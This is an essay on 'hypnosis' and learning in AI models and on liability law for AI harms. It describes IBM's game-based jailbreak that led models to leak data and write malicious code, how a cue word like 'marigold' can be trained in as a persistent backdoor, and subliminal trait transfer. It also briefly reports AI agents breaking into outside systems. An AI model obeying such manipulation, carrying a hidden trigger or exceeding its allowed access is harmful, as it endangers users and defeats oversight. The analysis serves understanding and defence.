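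The users' distress is still real. The woman who lost Barry lost something, whatever GPT-4o is, and so did people who had built their work around the model and got two weeks' notice. OpenAI also faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, so concern for users doesn't settle whether it should have kept the model, but it does support helping them through the change. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before its retirement, the answers included a request for more support for users who had grown attached to a particular model. The company published a page of guidance for them, which was worth doing whether or not a model can want anything.

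## Hypnosis: hidden instructions and implanted behaviour

A company can make a chatbot worse by adding one line to its system prompt, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Outsiders can also change a model's behaviour just by writing to it, which some researchers call hypnosis.

The word "hypnosis" brings to mind a person who does something strange at a hypnotist's suggestion and then returns to normal, with everyone blaming the hypnotist. People who apply the word to a model may infer that there is a sound model underneath, that the bad behaviour came from outside, and that whoever gave the instructions is responsible.

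This picture is doubtful even for people. Brain-wave measurements indicate that hypnotised people are awake, and a hypnotist can persuade them but not fully control them. Whether hypnosis can make people act against their moral standards has long been controversial.

### IBM's hypnotised chatbots

In August 2023, IBM researchers announced that they had been able to "successfully hypnotize five LLMs", a phrase OODA Loop quotes from IBM's own account, Security Intelligence's *Unmasking hypnotized AI*. Using only conversation, the researchers drew the models into games, several layers deep, in which the models had to give wrong answers to prove that they were "ethical and fair".

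Gizmodo reports that the models, which included OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Bard, then leaked confidential financial information, wrote malicious code, encouraged users to pay ransoms and advised drivers to go through red lights. Some did so more persuasively than others. The researchers did not have to tamper with the training data. Chenta Lee, who worked on the experiment, told Axios in *IBM researchers easily trick ChatGPT into hacking* (2023) that an attacker needs only English and a little knowledge of how developers train these models.

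The word "hypnotised" misdescribes the model's normal state, because a language model always responds to a prompt. The operator's system prompt and IBM's game both reach the model as tokens, and in these conversations the game had more effect on the output. Users who set up such a game know that the answers are unreliable, so the danger is greater when someone else's instructions get into a user's conversation, for example through a web page the chatbot reads.

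### Where the influence sits

IBM's experiment is one of three cases that people might call hypnosis. They need different remedies because the influence sits in different places.

| | Where the influence sits | When it ends | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | In the text that the model receives | When that text leaves the prompt, usually with the session | Starting a new session, and deleting any saved notes |
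| Trained-in trigger | In the weights, but it shows only when a cue appears | Not by itself | Going back to earlier weights, or retraining without the examples that taught it |
| Subliminal learning | In the weights, which acquired it from data that looks unrelated | Not by itself | The same, with a check on which model wrote the data |

A developer can fine-tune a model to make it less likely to go along with games like IBM's. This is a precaution rather than a repair, because the game did not change the model's weights.

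### A cue trained into the weights

Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a company's coding model on thousands of good programs and a few hundred faulty ones, and puts the word "marigold" in the prompt for every faulty one. The model may then write faulty programs when a prompt contains "marigold" and good ones otherwise. This resembles post-hypnotic suggestion, in which a hypnotist plants an instruction that the subject carries out later, on a cue.

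A second weight can give the toy model that chose between "mat" and "moon" a trigger. Its score for "mat" becomes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₂ is 1 if the prompt contains "marigold" and 0 if it doesn't. Let *w*₁ be 1, *w*₂ be −4 and *x*₁ be 2.

- Without the cue, the score is 2 and the probability of "mat" is 0.88.
- With the cue, the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12.

Now the developer trains the model further on ordinary sentences, hoping to remove any unwanted behaviour. The slope for the second weight is (*p* − 1) × *x*₂. Since *x*₂ is 0 in every ordinary sentence, the slope is 0 and the weight stays at −4. In a real model, most weights affect responses to many prompts, so further training might weaken a trigger by accident, but the developer can't count on that.

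Finding the cue by trial and error is impractical if it is even slightly unusual. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, and a program that tried a million a second would need 66 years to try them all. A developer who still has the fine-tuning data can find the cue much more easily, because the faulty examples all contain the same word. A filter could then block it. The closest thing this model has to a normal state is the weights saved before the contractor's work, and restoring them is a surer remedy than filtering.

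### Numbers that pass on a preference

Subliminal learning is stranger. Cloud and colleagues gave it that name in 2025, when they found that one model could pass a trait to another through data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, mainly with two small open-weight models. For a preference for wolves, it works like this:

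1. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets a system prompt telling it that it loves wolves.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything else, until it has 10,000 clean ones.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second copy, the student, on these lists. The student never gets the prompt about wolves.
4. They put 50 questions to the student, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

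Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After fine-tuning, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 percent when both fine-tuning and testing used its default system prompt, which calls it Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student need to share a starting model. Nief and colleagues mention the hypothesis that making one token more likely unavoidably makes some unrelated tokens more likely too, which would help explain this finding. Suppose a student has one weight, *w*, which starts at 0. Its score for the number 7 is 2*w*, and its score for "wolf" is *w*, so both start with a probability of 50 percent. If training on the teacher's lists raises the probability of 7 to 70 percent, *w* rises to 0.42 and the probability of "wolf" rises to 60 percent. In a different model, the score for "wolf" might be −*w*, and the same lists would lower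 its probability to 40 percent.

The effect also depends heavily on the system prompt. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned wolves, all with the same fine-tuning settings:

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no system prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the model Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Calls the model ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
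| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

Both large figures are for students that had the same named identity in fine-tuning and testing. When the researchers switched off what the student had learned at the word "Qwen" alone, most of the effect disappeared. The name therefore works rather like a post-hypnotic cue, although nobody chose it as one. Nief and colleagues compare the result with the trained-in triggers that Hubinger and colleagues studied in 2024.

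Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small correction to the weights, but only if the correction was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. But Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it works. The conclusion in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is therefore well supported for a few small open models, but it hasn't been tested on OpenAI's.

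"Hypnosis" fits this case the worst of the three. A hypnotist's suggestion means something to the subject, as would the word "wolf" flashed briefly in a film, but these numbers don't mean "wolf" in any language. They would probably have no effect on a model with different starting weights. There may also be no hypnotist, since a developer could pass on a trait by accident when training a new model on an older one's output.

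A developer can record which model wrote each dataset and use a teacher whose starting model is different from the student's. Inspecting the data more closely is a poor remedy, because the experiment's filter had already removed everything except numbers. Another group found that the effect disappears if training skips the tokens that the teacher and student would have predicted differently.

### The hypnotised defendant

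Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for the criminal laws of US states, nobody is guilty of an offence without a voluntary act or a failure to do something they could have done. Acts that the Code doesn't count as voluntary include reflexes, movements during sleep, and "conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion", which covers post-hypnotic suggestion too. Hawaii has a similar provision, and the commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature explains that a voluntary act depends on the defendant's own effort and determination.

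This rule doesn't carry over well to a model that somebody has manipulated. It excuses the hypnotised person, but prosecutors don't charge language models. The excuse would instead benefit the company that trained the model, which wasn't itself manipulated. It may have other good defences, such as having taken reasonable precautions against an unusual attack, but those don't depend on whether the model acted voluntarily.

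### The New York Times and the "hack"

OpenAI has made a related argument without using the word "hypnosis". When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it included 100 examples in which GPT-4 had apparently output several paragraphs of its articles. In a motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) answered that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". The argument had four parts:

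1. The examples took tens of thousands of attempts.
2. They relied on a bug and on deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use.
3. The prompts contained portions of the articles that the *Times* wanted the model to output.
4. Normal people don't use ChatGPT like this, so the examples don't show that it can replace a subscription.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT’s Copyright Case* sides with OpenAI on much else but calls the "hacked" label "a bit silly".

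In its reply, The New York Times (2024) called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had simply prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and that this was necessary only because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. The newspaper believed OpenAI was really objecting to what the investigation had exposed.

Judge Sidney Stein did not have to choose between these accounts in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), because at that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true. One claim was that OpenAI and Microsoft had knowingly contributed to infringement by their users. The companies cited a 1998 case that a publisher lost because the only infringer it could identify was its own lawyer, who had reproduced its compilation artificially. Stein thought this case was different because the *Times* had supplied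 more than 100 pages of examples and the newspapers also alleged widely publicised infringement by other users.

Stein also rejected a comparison with video recorders, whose makers are generally not liable for what people record. According to the complaints, OpenAI and Microsoft had provided users with the works as well as the means of copying them.

The ruling on users now matters much less. After the Supreme Court decided another case, *Cox v. Sony*, the newspapers agreed to drop the claim that the ruling concerned, and Stein dismissed it for good in August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The claims that OpenAI itself copied the articles remain.

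### From hacking to percentages

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule in their favour before any trial. OpenAI repeated the manipulation argument in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly using percentages. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 in which the model had reproduced text from the publishers' works word for word, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The longest verbatim passages any expert identified were 29 and 43 words long.

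The publishers' experts also tried to extract text from the models, using more than 250 million prompts and some settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those works.

These figures come from one party, and small percentages can still amount to large numbers. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim reproductions. According to PPC Land, the publishers say that OpenAI took 10.8 million articles, and 2.6 percent of those would be about 280,000.

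Filters also complicate the count because they lower the rate of reproduction without changing the weights. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed such a filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers have opposed OpenAI's request. The parties were still waiting for a ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

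### What a prompt can explain

Copied text can already be in a model even if it comes out only in response to an outsider's prompt, whereas the hypnosis metaphor suggests that the outsider put it there. The *Times*'s prompts contained the beginnings of articles, and the model output the paragraphs that came next. Repeated prompting can't explain this, because a model that hasn't memorised a long passage would practically never output it word for word, even in tens of thousands of attempts. The long continuations must have come from the weights, unless the system had fetched the article from the web, as OpenAI said it had in two examples that used ChatGPT's browsing feature. Researchers therefore accept extraction as evidence of memorisation even when the prompt is peculiar.

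OpenAI's own motion gives a good explanation of how the text got into the model. A model that trains on the same passage many times becomes more likely to complete it word for word, just as an American who hears "I pledge allegiance" may carry on with the rest. Hearing those words prompts the American to recite the pledge at that moment, but they can finish it only because they have repeated it so often before.

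OpenAI's argument is much stronger on other questions. A hundred examples selected from tens of thousands of attempts are almost no evidence of how often ordinary readers get articles from ChatGPT, and that frequency matters in assessing the harm to the newspaper's market. The kind of prompt may also affect who is responsible for a particular output. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for lyrics produced in response to simple requests, but a judge could reasonably decide differently if a user had worked for days to get round a filter.

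## Liability: who answers for a system said to learn

When an AI system causes harm, a court may have to decide who pays for it. European lawmakers began from the fact that such systems learn, which can suggest that a maker's responsibility is limited. A driving instructor may be responsible for a pupil's mistakes during a lesson, but not for habits the pupil picks up ten years later. If a product goes on learning after its sale, its maker could similarly argue that it isn't responsible for what the product has become. The comparison with schoolchildren helped Anthropic in a copyright case, and describing a system as learning might help a company contest liability for an injury.

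### The robot's trainer

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on damage caused by robots. The request, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), was a resolution with no legal force of its own. Members adopted it by 451 votes to 138, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an online summary. The reasoning in the preamble runs roughly like this:

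1. Existing rules work when someone can trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it.
2. Robots that learn from their own experience behave in ways that nobody can fully foresee.
3. The more independent a robot is, the less it is simply a tool in somebody's hands.
4. So the existing rules may not be enough.

Parliament proposed that "the longer a robot's training, the greater the responsibility of its trainer" should be. It warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills a robot acquires by itself, and insisted that, for now, a human, not the robot, must be responsible.

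Parliament's rule, which assigns a trainer more responsibility the longer the training lasts, suits a guard dog. A handler who has trained a dog for two years has shaped more of its behaviour than one who had it for an afternoon. For a language model, the length of training is a poor guide to responsibility. A developer with twice as many chips can finish the same training in roughly half the time, and extra training often makes a model safer. Suppose a developer trains a model for months, then a clinic carelessly fine-tunes it for an afternoon and it starts recommending dangerous doses. The rule would put most of the responsibility on the developer, though the clinic caused the harm.

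The distinction between training and self-learning works better, but it makes the problem smaller than Parliament feared. A model whose weights stay fixed after release acquires no skills by itself, so its behaviour comes from the people who trained it, wrote its prompts or connected it to other software. (Parliament was thinking of machines with bodies. Its proposed definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", which a chatbot doesn't have.)

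In the resolution's best-known passage, Parliament asked the Commission to consider, as one option, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good the damage they cause. The law already treats companies as persons, so the idea isn't absurd. But companies usually have money, whereas a robot would have only what somebody set aside for it. The other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, as for cars, and either could pay victims without making the robot a person.

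### Two kinds of learning in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "learn" both for how developers build a system and for how the system may change once people use it. Only the second kind of learning could weaken the maker's control. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that legislators kept those words when they amended the Act in July 2026.

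The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while it is in use. Because the AI Act's definition says only that a system "may" be adaptive, a system without this ability can still fall under the Act. A chatbot with fixed weights therefore counts as an AI system, and its developer can't avoid the Act by arguing that it has stopped learning.

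One duty does depend on whether a system learns after sale. Article 15, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to choose between job applicants. If such a system will "continue to learn", its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring program might recommend mostly men, retrain on the records of who got hired, and then recommend even more men.

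A system with fixed weights can get into the same kind of loop. Suppose a hiring assistant saves a note that applicants from a certain college interview badly, and adds the note to every later prompt. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system that has adapted may give different results for the same inputs, so whether this assistant "continues to learn" depends on what counts as its input. If the input is the recruiter's question, the assistant has adapted, because the same question now gets a different answer. It has not adapted if the input is the whole prompt, since the added note makes that a different input.

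The recruiter's question seems the better choice, because the Act regulates systems and the saved notes are part of the system. But the guidelines don't settle the point, and they aren't binding. The legislators may have been uneasy about the word "learn" too, since they put it in quotation marks in a recital on monitoring products after sale (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### Learning as a reason to expect more

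The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, even if customers only reach the system over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

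A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When judging this, courts must consider "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the product's release. The Commission's 2022 proposal, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* quotes it, mentioned only the ability to continue learning. The added words matter for language models because a company can give a chatbot a new feature, such as web search, without changing the model's weights.

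According to the European Union's explanation of the Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This addresses Parliament's worry in 2017 that a robot's learning might leave nobody to hold liable.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, though member states can remove this defence. A developer might use it for a previously unknown kind of failure, but could hardly use it for a chatbot that makes up facts, a problem researchers have known about for years.

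### A product that has learned nothing

Suppose a company releases an app in January 2027 that answers questions about medicines. The weights of its language model are fixed. In June the company adds web search, and the app repeats a dangerous dose from an online forum. A patient takes that dose and falls ill.

The model learned nothing between January and June. Normally a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. But under the Directive this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The company that added the search function is therefore in much the same position as one whose model learned the wrong dose by retraining itself.

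| Rule | Does it depend on learning after release? | Effect on a chatbot with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: definition of an AI system | No | Applies |
| AI Act: feedback loops in high-risk systems | Yes | Probably doesn't apply, unless saved notes count as learning |
| AI Act: accuracy, robustness and security of high-risk systems | No | Applies |
| Directive: ability to learn or acquire new features | Partly | Applies to new features |
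| Directive: defects from updates | No | Applies while the manufacturer has control |
| Directive: continuous learning that substantially changes a product | Yes | Doesn't apply, but a large enough update has the same effect |

The last row affects deadlines. An injured person normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product's release, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product.

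Control is harder to establish when the developer has published the weights. A hospital that downloads a model, fine-tunes it and puts it into service becomes the manufacturer if it has modified the product substantially and outside the developer's control. This is close to Parliament's idea that trainers should answer for their training, except that the hospital is liable because it changed the risk, not because of how long it trained the model. The Directive exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

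The patient who took the wrong dose would also find it easier to prove her claim. Nobody can yet say which weights produced a particular answer, so requiring claimants to show this would defeat nearly every claim. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. If the app was defective, the company can't reduce what it owes her by blaming someone else who contributed to the harm, such as an outsider whose hidden instructions had "hypnotised" the app.

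The weakness in her claim is that the Directive covers software but not information. The publisher of an e-book with the same wrong dose would not be liable under it, and the company could argue that its app also merely supplied information. The better view is probably that the company sold a program for answering medical questions, and the program worked badly. Unlike an e-book, the app selected a forum post and presented it as advice. But the Directive doesn't define the boundary between software and information.

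### Wording and blame

A statute can name the party who pays, but judges and juries still decide what happened and who was at fault. Researchers have tested whether the way people describe an AI system affects such judgments. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) starts from the portrait *Edmond de Belamy*, which Christie's auctioned for $432,500 in 2018. Christie's said that an algorithm had created it, but a group of French artists had chosen, printed and sold the image, apparently using code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who got none of the money.

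In their first study, participants read about a similar artwork and rated how responsible the AI and various people were for it. Those who saw the AI as more human-like than the typical participant gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the others. This is only a correlation. The second study had at least 320 participants, judging by the reported statistics. Some read about an AI that an artist used as a tool, and others read about an AI that was itself an artist.

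Readers of the "AI artist" version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When they divided a 400,000-dollar award or fine, the artist's share fell and the technologist's rose. Describing the AI as an agent therefore moved responsibility from the person who used the system towards the person who built it, rather than simply letting people off, as critics of such language usually fear. Epstein and colleagues point out that their design didn't isolate the effect of wording, because the "AI artist" version also described an AI that acted more independently.

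In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) described the same events in two ways to a final sample of 122 students. The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The researchers report that the first wording led people to hold the company less responsible, and they conclude that such language is dangerous.

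Their evidence is thin. On a scale from 1 to 100, the company's average responsibility was 72.1 with the human-like wording and 69.3 without it, a small difference in the opposite direction. The AI's averages were almost identical, at 49.9 and 49.1. The reported effect appears only in a statistical model that accounts for each student's experience with AI. An older experiment that Petersen and Almor describe provides better evidence that grammar can matter. People assigned Mrs Smith more blame for a fire, and more of its cost, when they read "she toppled the candle" than when they read "the candle toppled". Another team has replicated that result.

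Other experiments test whom people blame rather than how wording changes the blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a human told an AI to make money or an AI told a human to. When the recipient of the instruction independently decided to hack banks, participants mostly blamed the recipient, whether human or AI. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* is closer to Parliament's idea about trainers. Its 1,802 participants generally gave people more credit for good output if the model had been fine-tuned on those people's earlier work, but the fine-tuning made no significant difference to blame for harmful output, with a partial exception in China.

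### Where the machine's share goes

No court can order a language model to pay, so any blame that jurors assign to the model has to be reassigned. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a harmful weight-loss plan, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company running the system and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

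In the first round, 36 percent of participants blamed the AI. In the second, the AI's share of the blame often went to the user or the victim, not just the company. This happened in between 27 and 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on which of several reasonable methods is used to calculate it.

Shifting even a little fault from the AI to the victim can cost her a lot of money. Suppose she has lost $100,000, and a juror moves five percentage points of the AI's fault onto her. She would get $95,000 in most US states, but nothing in the few that still follow a rule called contributory negligence, under which any fault of her own bars her claim.

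Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a victim should be able to collect the full amount owed from any company or user who was careless with generative AI. This would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, such as a scammer who has disappeared, but not when it shifts to the victim, whose share would still be deducted from the award. A simpler precaution would be to tell jurors at the outset that the AI can't bear any fault, so that they never assign it a share they then have to reassign. The experiment didn't test this, since every participant considered the AI first.

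### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. A chatbot there said customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow applications after travel.

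Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. That wording is Rivers's summary, though commentators often quote it as the airline's own claim.

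Rivers called the argument "remarkable". He wrote that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

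The decision has little bearing on learning. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. It could have been a language model or a script with fixed answers, and Rivers's reasoning would apply to either. Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's comment *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A ruling from a small-claims tribunal carries little weight elsewhere, but in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a much larger case, the Munich court also held a company responsible for its chatbot's answers.

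The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. If a help-desk clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline would still have owed Moffatt the money.

### Product or employee

Some legal scholars would apply that rule about employees to AI systems, while others prefer product liability. The two approaches differ in who pays and for what. This comparison uses the product rules of the EU Directive and the example of Mia Müller, the imaginary nurse whom a clinic's chatbot accused of theft.

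| Harm | Treating the AI as a product | Treating the AI like an employee |
|---|---|---|
| An app's wrong dose makes a patient ill | The manufacturer pays if the app was defective | The clinic using it pays if a careful employee would not have given that advice |
| A chatbot's mistake costs Moffatt money | Nobody pays, because the loss is purely financial | The airline pays |
| A chatbot accuses Ms Müller of theft | Nobody pays, unless it causes her a recognised illness | The clinic pays if it would have to pay for a receptionist's accusation |
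| An AI agent breaks into a company's computers | Nobody pays, because only natural persons can claim | Whoever ran the agent pays, if this happened in the course of its task |

The product rules reach the developer, who is the only one able to fix the weights, and they don't require anyone to decide what a careful chatbot would have done. Their weakness is that they leave out many kinds of loss, which other laws may or may not cover. The case in the last row is no longer hypothetical, since Nguyen and colleagues mention that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

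Treating the AI like an employee fills most of those gaps and gives the company that chose to use a chatbot a reason to supervise it. But it also gives the company a defence available to employers, who usually aren't liable for what an employee does entirely outside the job, such as robbing a customer on the way home. The company could describe any sufficiently strange output in the same way, and so bring back the excuse that its system had become something it couldn't control. Unlike an employee who robs a customer, a chatbot has no private purposes outside the job and no money of its own for a victim to sue for.

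Legislators can keep the useful half of the employee rule, making a company answer for what its AI systems do in its name, without comparing those systems to employees. Rivers reached that result by treating the chatbot as part of a website. Together with product liability for developers, such a rule would cover all four cases in the table, and nobody would have to decide whether the system had learned anything. The companies would still have to divide the damages. Colorado's legislature has set a rule for this in some discrimination claims, in a 2026 law that Nguyen and colleagues describe. When an automated system has materially influenced an important decision about someone, courts divide the fault between its developer and the company that used it according to how much each was to blame.
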